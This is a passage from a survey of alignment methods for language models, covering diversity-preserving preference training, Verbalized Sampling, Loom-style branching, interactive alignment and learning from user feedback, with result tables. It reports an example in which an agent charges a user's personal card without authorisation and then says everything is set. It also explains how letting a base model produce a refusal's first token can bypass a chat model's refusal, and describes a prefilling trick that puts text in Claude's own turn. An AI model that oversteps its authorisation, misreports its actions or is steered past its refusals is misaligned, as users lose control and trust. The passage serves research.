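| Qwen3 4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 → 2.9 | 81.7 → 81.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 10.4 → 8.3 | 82.3 → 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 22.5 → 19.2 | 74.3 → 68.4 |

ReDiPO recovered more than half of the lost variety on every model. The safety improvements are within the margin of error, so the more cautious conclusion is that ReDiPO did not make the models less safe on this test. Llama became worse at following instructions, but it declined even more with ordinary DPO and with DivPO, so the additional training may have contributed more to the decline than the emphasis on diversity.

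DivPO showed no improvement here, but this was a competitor's implementation. It rated responses as more unusual if they had a lower probability per token, which can reflect odd wording as much as a new idea.

In the Olmo runs, the number of distinct answers was 7.4 with the full ReDiPO method. Choosing pairs at random lowered it to 5.8, almost the same as before training, and removing the rewriting step lowered it to 6.6. Rewriting does not always preserve the original idea. One of the researchers checked 30 rewrites per model and found that the topic was at least partly preserved in 70 per cent of those for Qwen and about 90 per cent for the other models.

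A comparison with DDPO, which gives more weight to pairs whose chosen response is unusual, shows that greater diversity can come with worse safety and instruction-following. After training on creative writing prompts, Qwen gave 6.8 distinct answers in ten with DDPO and 5.9 with ReDiPO. But the DDPO model fulfilled 30 per cent of harmful requests and followed only 57 per cent of precise instructions. ReDiPO's rate of harmful answers was 7.5 per cent in this experiment, above the original model's 4.2, so its good safety result may depend on the training prompts.

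Preparing the data takes 48 generations per prompt, including rewrites, plus the judging. This is done only once, and the trained model takes no longer to answer. All three models were small, and Samuel and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights.

### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized Sampling changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee". Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, so it repeats the same joke when asked for one, but gives several different jokes when asked for a list with probabilities because a typical list contains several.

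They also argue that the stated probabilities approximate how common the answers were in the pretraining data. Asked repeatedly for a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet mostly named California or Texas. When it listed states with probabilities, the probabilities averaged over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

For each creative writing task, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 responses to each of 100 prompts and scored diversity as 100 minus the average similarity in meaning between responses. The table compares ordinary prompting, a request for a list of five responses, and Verbalized Sampling.

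| Task | One answer | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized Sampling produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary prompting, but 59 to 89 per cent of the gain came from asking for a list. In human ratings, also asking for probabilities added almost nothing for jokes but accounted for about two-thirds of the gain for poems.

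For still more variety, users can request only responses with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.01. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds gave more varied output.

The basic prompt lowered writing quality by about 4 points in smaller models and 3 in larger ones, from typical scores in the 60s. Asking the model to reason first removed most of this loss in smaller models and slightly improved quality in larger ones. On factual questions with many valid answers, such as naming a US state, the share of valid answers that appeared at least once in 100 samples rose from 10 to 67 per cent, while the share of correct responses fell from 100 to 96 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of safety.

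For someone who wants many answers, the method takes about as much computation as asking many times. Someone who wants only one answer has to generate five and choose among them. Always choosing the one with the highest stated probability would bring back much of the original sameness.

### Two models writing one answer

Another way to use a base model's variety is to let it write part of the answer. Samuel and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues in which software decides, for each token, whether to draw it from the base model or the aligned one. In a story, for example, the base model might supply a monster's name and the aligned model most of the surrounding sentence. Zhu and colleagues produce training data by having a base model write complete drafts, which an instruct model then refines.

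These methods need no new training, but they require more computation for every answer. Choosing between the two models at each token requires keeping both in memory, and each has to process the text that the other wrote. Writing a draft and then refining it means generating the answer twice. Both methods also need access to the base model, which most companies do not offer for their commercial assistants.

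When a base model and a chat model generate an answer together, its safety depends on which model generates which tokens. Lin and colleagues found that base and chat models differ most on stylistic and safety-related tokens, including those that begin a refusal. If the base model generates the token where a refusal would begin, the answer may continue without the chat model's refusal.

### Can sampling restore what training removed?

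Karouzos, Tan and Aletras concluded from their Olmo 3 study that changing how a finished model generates text cannot by itself restore lost diversity. Results from Zhang and colleagues seem to contradict this. On a poem task, the DPO version of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 kept 23.8 per cent of the base model's diversity with ordinary prompting and 66.8 per cent with Verbalized Sampling.

The studies disagree partly because they tried different changes to the prompt. The only one Karouzos and colleagues tried was suppressing the model's written reasoning, and they still asked for a single answer. Their result is therefore weak evidence about other prompts.

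Tülu's diversity scores at each stage of training suggest that both groups may be partly right. The base model scored 45.4. With ordinary prompting, the score was 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it was about 30 after both stages. Verbalized Sampling therefore made up for nearly all of the further loss from DPO, but it did not recover the roughly one-third of the base model's diversity lost during SFT. The lasting loss from SFT fits the view of Karouzos and colleagues that SFT data largely determines how much variety survives. The recovery after DPO fits the theory of reward optimisation, in which DPO makes answers rare without removing them.

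The model can see the earlier items in its list and avoid repeating them, but this can't fully explain why its responses look varied. Thirty responses in lists of five form 435 pairs, and 86 per cent of those pairs combine responses from different lists.

The comparison still has weaknesses. Some of the base model's diversity is incoherence, so recovering all of it would not be the right goal. Poems are an easy case, and Olmo 3's Think line, which learned from only two teachers, may have less diversity left to recover. Samuel and colleagues found that prompting their small instruct models to be diverse worked much less well than training them with ReDiPO. A more direct test would be to try Verbalized Sampling on Olmo 3's checkpoints and count only correct answers.

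Even where it works, Verbalized Sampling does not change how the model responds to ordinary prompts, so people who each ask for one joke about coffee will still mostly get the same joke.

### Who chooses the target?

Soft preference learning, MARA, inverse probability scaling and stance-distribution matching all optimise a reward. DivPO and ReDiPO use a reward model to select their pairs, then train with DPO, which has an implicit reward. Verbalized Sampling uses no reward, but people apply it to models already trained with one. None of these methods resolves objections to the reward itself.

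These methods replace one target distribution with another, and someone has to choose the new one. The table shows the target distributions of several methods when labellers split 60 to 40 between two views, the reference model assigns both views equal probability, and β is 0.1.

| Method | Target split | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 98/2 | The labellers' majority, amplified |
| Soft preference learning, λ = 1 | 60/40 | The labellers' votes |
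| MARA, both views above the threshold | 50/50 | The developer's threshold |
| Stance matching, 50/50 target, γ = 1 | 59/41 | The developer's target and the reward |
| Verbalized Sampling | Whatever the model states | Mostly the text it learned from |

None of these is right for every question. If the 40 per cent misread the question, RLHF's answer is best. If they hold a different but reasonable view, matching their share represents the labellers fairly, though not necessarily the users. An even split protects small minorities but can make a fringe belief look as common as a mainstream one. Frequencies in web text reflect who writes online.

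Small technical choices can settle such questions without anyone discussing them. MARA does not help a view that scores just below its threshold. In ReDiPO, the model that measures similarity determines which answers count as different. Dierking and colleagues chose targets that gave no weight to neutral answers, so their training discouraged a model from taking a middle position, even though that is a reasonable view on some questions. They leave open how developers should choose such targets.

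## Steering a model through interaction while it is being used

Soft preference learning, MARA and stance-distribution matching need a developer to choose a target before anyone uses the model. Users can instead choose the target themselves during each conversation. Alignment then depends partly on how the person and the model work together, so a better tool can improve it without changing the model's weights.

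Two communities have worked on this idea, mostly separately. Enthusiasts for base models have built tools and described what happened when they used them. Researchers in human-computer interaction have analysed interfaces and run user studies, some with control groups. The user studies are much stronger evidence than the enthusiasts' descriptions, though they test more modest ideas.

### Branching, selecting and editing

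The Cyborgism proposal, which came out of Conjecture in 2023 with janus as a main contributor, was a plan to speed up alignment research with language models without building autonomous agents. It leaves the base model unchanged, whereas most plans turn the model into a research assistant. The person supplies what the model lacks, such as lasting goals and the ability to stay on a subject, while the model contributes broad knowledge and can keep generating varied continuations. Ideally, only the person's preferences steer the work. Proponents object to RLHF partly because they think it gives the model preferences of its own, which filter everything the user sees.

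The standard tool for this is Loom, which displays a model's continuations as a branching tree. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, describe an early version built for writing fiction with GPT-3. A session on a research question might go like this:

1. The user writes the start of a document in which useful ideas would naturally appear, such as notes from a workshop on why safety tests fail.
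2. The user asks for five continuations of about 50 tokens each. Loom attaches them to the opening as five branches.
3. The user reads them. Perhaps two repeat the opening, one turns into a story and two contain an idea. The user picks one of those two and corrects a sentence in it.
4. The user generates five more continuations from the corrected text. If the argument falls apart a few rounds later, the user finds the earlier fork on a map of the tree and tries the other promising branch.
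5. The user combines the best parts of both branches and reads the result as a single document.

socketteer, in *loom*, the tool's public code repository, lists functions for most of these steps, including generating a chosen number of branches, editing text in place and rearranging the tree.

Users can exert a lot of control just by choosing among a model's continuations. Twenty rounds with five options each allow 5²⁰ paths, or about 95 trillion, though many will be similar. janus reported being able to steer a text almost anywhere without writing a word, but only a little at a time. Each choice is best-of-N sampling with a person in place of the reward model. Because the user judges the options, there is no learned score to over-optimise.

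The method needs a model whose continuations differ, so its users prefer base models. Loom can also place branches automatically, by sampling different next tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a token with a 99 per cent chance normally gets the only branch, while three tokens with a 33 per cent chance each all get one. text-davinci-002 often gave a single token a probability above 99 per cent, and a model that nearly always did so would produce a tree with hardly any forks.

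The evidence that Loom works comes from Reynolds and McDonell's five testers, who wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages. Three of them reported a new sense of creative freedom. But when generating text was easy and editing it was hard, the testers drifted into passively picking continuations, and flaws in the interface could damage their feeling that the work was theirs. Whether the person is steering the model therefore depends on details of the interface's design.

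janus said that GPT-3 had not been of much direct help with alignment research, the purpose Cyborgism proposed, but had helped indirectly by giving a better feel for how such models behave. One reader asked how anyone could tell whether a person was still in control of the partnership, and another described losing sleep and no longer feeling a boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text. janus replied that seeing several continuations side by side weakens this effect, because each is obviously one of many. That is plausible, but it is one experienced user's impression.

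The proposal also warns that it could defeat its own purpose. Every time a user picks one branch out of five, the tool could record one chosen and four rejected responses. A developer could use these preference pairs to train a reward model or run DPO. The proposal predicts a constant temptation to collect such data and automate the human part.

### Several models and people in one conversation

Act I also explored unscripted use, but in groups. Its fundraising appeal, Manifund's *Act I*, describes chat channels in 2024 where people and AI systems took part as equals. Models could reply at the same time, choose whom to address, and start or leave conversations. The participants included Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, along with fictional and historical characters, many played by the Llama base model. Three or four people typically took part each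 day, and the organisers did not leave models talking to each other unattended.

The idea was that models behave differently in a group than in a one-on-one conversation, and that future AI systems will mostly meet each other in groups. The appeal reports that refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet spread to other participants, including base models, but that some models became more resistant to refusing after seeing and discussing them. Several characters running on the same Claude model began to treat themselves as a single being, though nobody had told them they shared a model. Once, a character called on Claude Opus to help a Llama model that had started producing gibberish, and the Llama model recovered.

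The first observation needs no special theory, because a base model that sees refusals in its context is likely to produce more of them. The others are harder to assess, because the appeal gives examples but no counts, and no comparison to show how often a gibbering model would have recovered without help. Ivan Vendrov, a supporter, commented that the state of the research was hard to follow and asked for fuller write-ups. The organisers considered failing to pass on their findings one of the main risks.

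Act I aimed to influence later models through their training data rather than through rewards, although most of its participants had already been through reward training. The organisers hoped to publish selected conversations in which people and AI systems cooperate well, so that future models would be trained on them. The people who chose the conversations would judge what counts as good behaviour, much as the writers of synthetic stories do in alignment pretraining.

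### Amplifiers instead of assistants

A related proposal is for developers to train models as amplifiers instead of assistants. An assistant is a separate character who does what the user asks, while an amplifier would predict what the user would have produced with more time or resources. The amplifier would take the current state of the work and the user's goal as input, and output the next state of the work.

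How safe this approach is depends on which resources the prediction assumes the user has. For someone writing fiction, the simplest version predicts the story that person would write alone in a few hours. This prediction has a right answer in principle, because the person could actually write the story. A version that allows a year of work is less certain, and it hardly makes sense for many tasks, such as an email to a manager, because nobody would spend a year on them. If the imagined user can also hire people, the model has to predict employees who may have their own aims and may deceive. The most extreme version assumes a helper who does everything for free and is always kind. According to the proposal, this helper is the ordinary AI assistant, and nothing in the real world determines how it would behave in a new situation.

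The argument for safety is that ordinary autocomplete would produce text hostile to a user only if the user was about to type such text. But the version with the clearest right answer can do no better than the user working alone, and the more capable versions lose the firm connection to reality that made the idea attractive. An amplifier would also repeat a user's misconceptions, and nothing would lead it to refuse a user who wanted to do harm. The author hoped to avoid reinforcement learning but acknowledged that competitive models might need it.

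The author tried out the proposal without training a model, by giving Claude Opus 4 earlier writing and an outline of the post and asking it to predict the finished text. The drafts were closer to the author's style than those Claude wrote as an assistant, but they still needed substantial editing, and the author wrote some parts from scratch.

### The dispute over conditioning and RLHF

Many supporters of these ideas think that conditioning a base model, which means giving it a context that makes the wanted text likely, is safer than training it with rewards. They argue that an unmodified model draws on a distribution learned from the real world. Training it to be politer makes it predict a world in which people are politer, and nobody knows how else that world differs from the real one.

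Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, disagreed. He accepted that post-training reduces the variety of a model's output but said this was intentional. He attributed most of the differences janus had described to SFT, and could not see what safety property a model loses when it predicts human demonstrators instead of internet text. He also argued that conditioning makes a model write like something that pursues goals, which is the effect its supporters fear from RLHF. This happens because, to get useful work out of a base model, a user has to set up a context in which the text comes from a capable agent, or ask which action would bring about some result.

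A little algebra supports part of his case. If C is the condition that a text is useful, Bayes' rule gives

P(y | C) = π₀(y) · P(C | y) / P(C).

Keeping only the drafts that meet a criterion C samples from the RLHF optimum π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, with the reward r(y) = log P(C | y) and β = 1. Suppose that 10 per cent of a base model's drafts read as if a determined agent had written them, and that 5 per cent of those are useful, compared with 0.5 per cent of the rest. If a Loom user keeps only the useful drafts, about 53 per cent of them will be agent-like, even though the model has had no further training.

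Conditioning and reward training still differ in practice. Developers usually set β far below 1, so reward training can amplify a preference much more than conditioning does. Conditioning also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a different prompt produces different behaviour. One commenter added that a pure predictor has no incentive to steer its output towards its own aims, even when writing a deceitful character's lines, whereas a model trained for reward might. Christiano thought this came close to magical thinking and asked for a concrete account of how a reward-trained model would work against its user.

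The experimental evidence mentioned in the discussion did not settle whether RLHF causes sycophancy. Anthropic found that large models agreed with users' stated views about as often with no RLHF as with a great deal of it, which suggests that prediction alone can produce sycophancy. janus questioned whether the models with no RLHF were true base models, because the starting model in Anthropic's earlier work had already learned to imitate a polite assistant.

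Another disagreement is over whether a prompt can make a chat model behave like a base model. Companies rarely offer base models, so enthusiasts try to get similar behaviour from chat models like Claude. The amplifier trial used a trick discovered by janus, which puts text that Claude would never write in Claude's own turn so that the model continues as if it had written it. The essayist Gwern doubted that this recovers the base model, and thought it might only make the assistant imitate one. An imitation could look right but lack the rare continuations that give a base model much of its value. Gwern suggested tests such as asking for random numbers or surnames, or comparing the model's token probabilities with those of a real base model. Those who replied explained how the prompt worked but reported no such tests. The results for Verbalized Sampling suggest that a prompt can recover some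 of a base model's variety, but not all of it.

Critics complain more broadly that this community seldom tests its claims. One asked whether anybody had tried to falsify them or offered a bold bet. Another objected to leading prompts and a mystical tone. A sympathetic reader replied that Act I had listed ways it might fail to generalise. The same reader said that treating language models as simulators of characters is itself a prediction that more capable models could refute, but neither the list nor the prediction is a test.

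One exception is janus's test of how well GPT-4's base model could guess the author of a forum comment from the text alone. The model gave Gwern a probability of about 92 per cent for one comment and gave the right author about 6 per cent for another. The weaker davinci-002 gave about 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent respectively. Anyone with access to the models could repeat the test, but it covers only two comments and measures what a base model can infer, not whether people do better work with one.

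### Agreeing on the goal, the process and the result

People used to operate software by choosing commands, but now they describe an outcome and let the system work out how to reach it. Interface researchers start from the difficulty this creates. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) divide it into three parts, using a request to "write a TODO app" as their example.

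Specification alignment means agreeing on what to make. The request leaves out the programming language, the platform and the features, so the assistant might first describe the app it plans to write and let the user correct the description. Process alignment means agreeing on how to make it, such as which code libraries to use. Evaluation alignment means helping the user check the result, perhaps by running the app in a safe environment or explaining the code to a beginner. Checking that an output works is easier than understanding it, and Terry and colleagues treat these as separate levels of support.

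A system can act before the user agrees to a plan and let the user correct the outcome if the action uses few resources and is reversible, but the user should confirm the plan first if the action uses many resources, is dangerous or is permanent. A system can also explain its steps after producing a result. For example, Liu and colleagues built a spreadsheet tool that writes code from a request and then translates the code into plain-language steps. The user edits the steps, and the tool generates new code from them. Participants in their study found the steps useful for understanding and debugging the code.

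An agent can complete a task but go about it in the wrong way. In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) describe an agent that has to book a flight. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's personal card and reports that everything is set. The user had authorised the booking but not the use of the card. For long-term use, they also require that an agent adapt to its user without turning a one-off exception into a permanent rule, and that users adjust their trust to what the agent can do. For example, a user who stops reading full itineraries after several good bookings has adapted to the agent but may not be better off.

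Standard benchmarks miss failures in which a model gives correct answers in a form users can't verify. According to *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), such a model fails at evaluation alignment, however high its truthfulness score.

Both frameworks are conceptual and come without experiments. They work with any model, including one trained by RLHF, so they complement reward training more than they replace it. Terry and colleagues deliberately leave out AI safety and malicious use. A system can follow a user's goal, method and standards perfectly while helping that user hurt someone else, so a developer still has to decide what the model should refuse.

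### Letting the model ask the questions

People often can't describe what they want until they see examples. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview them. They describe the aim as minimising

α · (the user's effort) + β · (disagreement between the model's decisions and the user's),

where α and β here are simply weights. In the experiment they fixed the effort at five minutes and compared the accuracy.

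The test covered three domains where people reasonably differ: which articles someone would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 either invented cases for the user to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. Other participants instead wrote a short paragraph about their preferences, and for articles some labelled examples. Afterwards the participants judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from the transcript or the paragraph. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the user said yes and 0.2 when the user said no.

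The preregistered study had 388 participants. Interviews beat written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons on the final score, and in seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in every setting, although the difference was not statistically significant for the moral questions. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

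On email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the participants' paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Chance may explain part of the drop, but the example shows why a model can follow a written instruction faithfully and still miss what a person wants. Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews changed people's opinions. Answers were distributed in much the same way among people who had talked to GPT-4 and people who had only written a paragraph.

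This is the clearest controlled evidence that interaction can supply information that a prompt leaves out. The method needs no training or reward beyond whatever OpenAI used to train GPT-4. However, the evidence covers only short interviews about yes-or-no decisions, and GPT-4 only predicted users' choices rather than carrying out longer tasks for them. The improvement was also far from universal.

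### Rewarding the whole conversation

Ordinary RLHF does little to encourage a model to ask questions. A labeller who compares two replies will usually prefer the one that attempts an answer, even if a question would have led to a better answer later. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by scoring a reply by how the rest of the conversation is likely to go.

For each candidate reply, software simulates the next few turns, with GPT-4o mini playing a user who has a goal that the assistant cannot see. The reward is the average, over these simulations, of

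task success − a penalty for length + an AI judge's score for engagement.

Wu and colleagues used PPO and DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with rewards that take into account simulated later turns of the conversation. For example, when a user requests a function that splits a text file into words, the model could write the code immediately but also remove common words, which the user didn't want, or it could first ask which options the user needs. A judge of single replies prefers the code because it looks complete. The multi-turn reward favours the question because, two simulated turns later, only the question has led to correct code. The table compares one of the DPO versions with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions, all in conversations with simulated users.

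| Measure | Original | Prompted | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: engagement score out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Task success improves modestly. By far the largest improvement is in engagement, which an AI judge scored and which was part of the reward.

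Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 paid participants, who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. They report that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time participants needed by 10.4 per cent. Participants rated 57 per cent of the documents written with CollabLLM 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39 per cent of those written with the original model. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another that CollabLLM asked for information it already had.

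On a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. The drawback was that it answered fewer clear questions directly, 72 per cent compared with the original model's 90 per cent.

CollabLLM trains a model to interact better with users, but it still optimises a reward. That reward comes from reference solutions, an AI judge and a simulated user, so the usual risks of a flawed reward apply. The simulated user's goal is also fixed from the start; for documents, the goal was to reproduce an existing article. Long and Chilton, however, emphasise that real users often discover what they want along the way.

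The quality of the simulated user matters a great deal. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulator. Some simulators were language models told to play a user. Another was the same language model after SFT on messages real people had sent to chatbots. The table shows how the trained assistants did on 1,024 tasks from real conversations, as judged by AI.

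| Simulated user during training | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% |
| Role-playing model, real first message | 59.9% |
| Role-playing model with varied personalities | 61.3% |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68.4% |

In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the basic role-player won 51 per cent of comparisons with the untrained one, no better than chance, while the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58 per cent. Suh and colleagues attribute the first result to role-players being too cooperative and orderly, so the assistant never learns to cope with people who rephrase things confusingly or lose patience. A larger role-playing model did not help, but a larger model trained on real messages did.

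This is consistent with the CollabLLM study, which also used a role-player and still pleased its participants. CollabLLM explicitly rewarded engagement, and its participants wrote documents, one of the tasks used in training. A role-player may be enough to teach a model to ask about a draft without preparing it for users in general. The realistic simulator helped most in creative writing, where the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the judges' criteria than the one trained with the basic role-player. Mathematics and programming showed no significant difference.

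## Learning from ordinary conversations with users

The best simulated user in the study by Suh and colleagues was trained on messages that real people sent to chatbots. Such messages can also be used to train an assistant directly. A user who replies "I said YES or NO only" points out a fault in the previous answer without a company having to pay an annotator to find it. Three recent methods train on such replies. They differ in how they turn a reply into a training signal and how much they still depend on a reward.

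### How often users give feedback

Researchers often cite a figure of about 30 per cent for the share of conversations that contain user feedback. It comes from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). One author read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models. Removing chats that were offensive or not in English left 223, of which 77, or 35 per cent, contained feedback. Across the 101 cases of feedback in these chats, users rephrased their request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, corrected the model 18 times, called it wrong without further detail 13 times and praised it only nine times.

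*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as 30 per cent of conversations containing feedback, without mentioning that the sample included only conversations that continued after the first answer. Only about a third of the conversations in the collection did. If the sample is typical, roughly 12 per cent of all the conversations contain feedback.

Other counts use WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages. In about 36 per cent of those after the opening message, users tried an earlier request again and gave some feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found criticism in only 17 per cent of follow-ups from the same collection.

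The gap probably reflects different definitions of feedback. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asks what it means to wear a hood in a fictional world, then asks how the world's social classes see it. The second question could be a complaint about the first answer or simply a follow-up. Automatic detection adds further error. The 2024 extractor flagged 134 passages in the hand-read sample, but only 58 matched the 101 cases the human reader had found.

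Praise is rare in all these counts, at 1 or 2 per cent of follow-ups in WildChat. Users have more reason to correct a model than to thank it, because a correction may get them a better answer. Praise also seems to be a weak guide to which answers a model should imitate. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on praised answers, it beat the original in 78 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4, but fine-tuning on randomly chosen chats gave 75 per cent. The newer methods therefore concentrate on complaints and corrections.

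### Scoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the fact that a language model can often correct an answer once it has the user's complaint in its context. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), trains the model to behave that way before the complaint arrives. Each training example has three parts: the conversation so far (x), the response (y) and the user's next message (o). Training then takes three steps:

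1. Compute the probability that the model gives each token of y when the prompt contains only x.
2. Add o to the prompt, described as a future message from the user that should guide the answer, and compute the probabilities of the same tokens again.
3. Adjust the weights so that the model's predictions without o move towards its predictions with o.

The signal for token i is the change in its log-probability, which the researchers call its advantage:

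Aᵢ = log[π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)].

A positive advantage makes the token more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Equivalently, training minimises the loss

L = Σᵢ KL(π(· | x, earlier tokens) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, earlier tokens)),

where the dot stands for every possible next token. The bar means that the second distribution, which comes from the same model, serves as a fixed target during each update. In practice Kleine Buening and colleagues use only the advantages of the tokens in the response. This gives the same update on average, provided that the model being trained wrote the response.

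In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model replies "YES, water is wet." The user objects: "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, using invented probabilities, that after "YES" the model originally gave a comma 0.8 and the end of the answer 0.2, and that the objection changes these to 0.1 and 0.9. The comma's advantage is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, and this position adds about 1.36 to the loss. Training lowers the comma's probability, so the model becomes more likely to stop after one word. "YES" is about as likely with the objection as without it, so training leaves its probability almost unchanged. A reward model would normally give the whole answer one score, whereas this signal shows where the answer went wrong.

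The method needs no separate step to decide whether a message contains feedback. In one example, a user asked for an email to a colleague. When the user's next message asked for 27 × 4, the advantages were close to zero throughout the email. When it instead asked for a more formal version, informal words such as "Hey" and "Just" had strongly negative advantages.

### Results on WildChat

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. About 14,000 conversations included a follow-up, which gave around 50,000 training examples. The table shows scores before and after training. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4.1 judged the mathematics, programming and creative writing prompts, and the other two tests have checkable answers.

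| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Precise instructions | Mathematics and programming | Creative writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

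Most of the gains are small, but they come with almost no losses. The one large gain, on AlpacaEval 2 for Qwen3 4B, is less certain because the researchers chose the learning rate using that model. When trained on a random sample of WildChat of the same size, Qwen3 8B still improved on AlpacaEval 2 (to 50.7) and on precise instructions (to 84.5), but fell slightly in mathematics and programming (to 13.4). Selecting conversations that contain feedback therefore helps, though the method works to some extent without this selection.

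GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the responses in these conversations, so the model might have improved by learning to copy them. To check this, Kleine Buening and colleagues applied ordinary SFT to the same responses. Qwen3 4B's AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so imitation does not explain the improvement. Shuffling the follow-ups between conversations would test more directly how much the improvement depends on what the users wrote.

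### Rewriting the answer after a complaint

Jin and colleagues' reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI) has a model write out the better answer. One WildChat user asked for a 2,000-word essay on political ideologies, received about 1,500 words and replied "i said 2000 + word". In a case like this, the first version of RLHI gives a language model the original answer and the user's reply, and asks for a revision. The two answers then form a preference pair, with the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

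A language model also reads each user's past messages and lists up to five preferences, such as a liking for analogies, in a profile that Jin and colleagues call a persona. DPO training then uses the pairs, with the user's persona added to each prompt. The trained model can therefore learn a revision that suits one user without making it the default for everyone.

The second version covers requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 responses to each, and an existing reward model scores them with the user's profile in its prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair for DPO. This is close to ordinary reward optimisation, except that the reward depends on the user's profile.

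Jin and colleagues applied both versions to Llama 3.1 8B. To avoid training on OpenAI's output, they kept the users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama. The users' complaints therefore referred to the old answers, and some of the new answers may not have had the same faults.

The main test used the last five conversations of each of 100 users, which were held back for this purpose. OpenAI's o3 inferred each user's preferences from earlier conversations, then played that user and compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, with a profile in the prompt in every case.

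| Training | Personalisation | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 29.2 | 31.3 |
| New answers written without the feedback | 54.6 | 40.4 | 47.3 |
| Revisions guided by the feedback | 62.5 | 44.5 | 54.9 |
| Reward model without profiles | 54.2 | 42.8 | 48.4 |
| Reward model with profiles | 62.3 | 44.7 | 52.5 |

The model achieved about two-thirds of the overall gain from revisions when it rewrote its answers without reading any feedback. Reading the feedback added 7.6 points overall and about the same to personalisation. It made almost no difference on AlpacaEval 2, which involves no particular user. The model scored 35.2 with feedback and 34.7 without, compared with 20.9 before training.

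Ten people also compared answers for 50 conversation turns each. They preferred the two versions of RLHI to Llama without RLHI training 72.6 and 74.0 per cent of the time, respectively. This is the only human evaluation of any of the three methods. The participants were recruited and were not the users who had written the messages, and they did not compare RLHI with rewriting that ignored the feedback.

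No public logs of real conversations about mathematics were available, so Jin and colleagues used simulated users who said only which step of a solution was wrong. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. The location of each error came from human annotations, so the feedback was more reliable than a typical user's would be.

### Using the rejected answer alone

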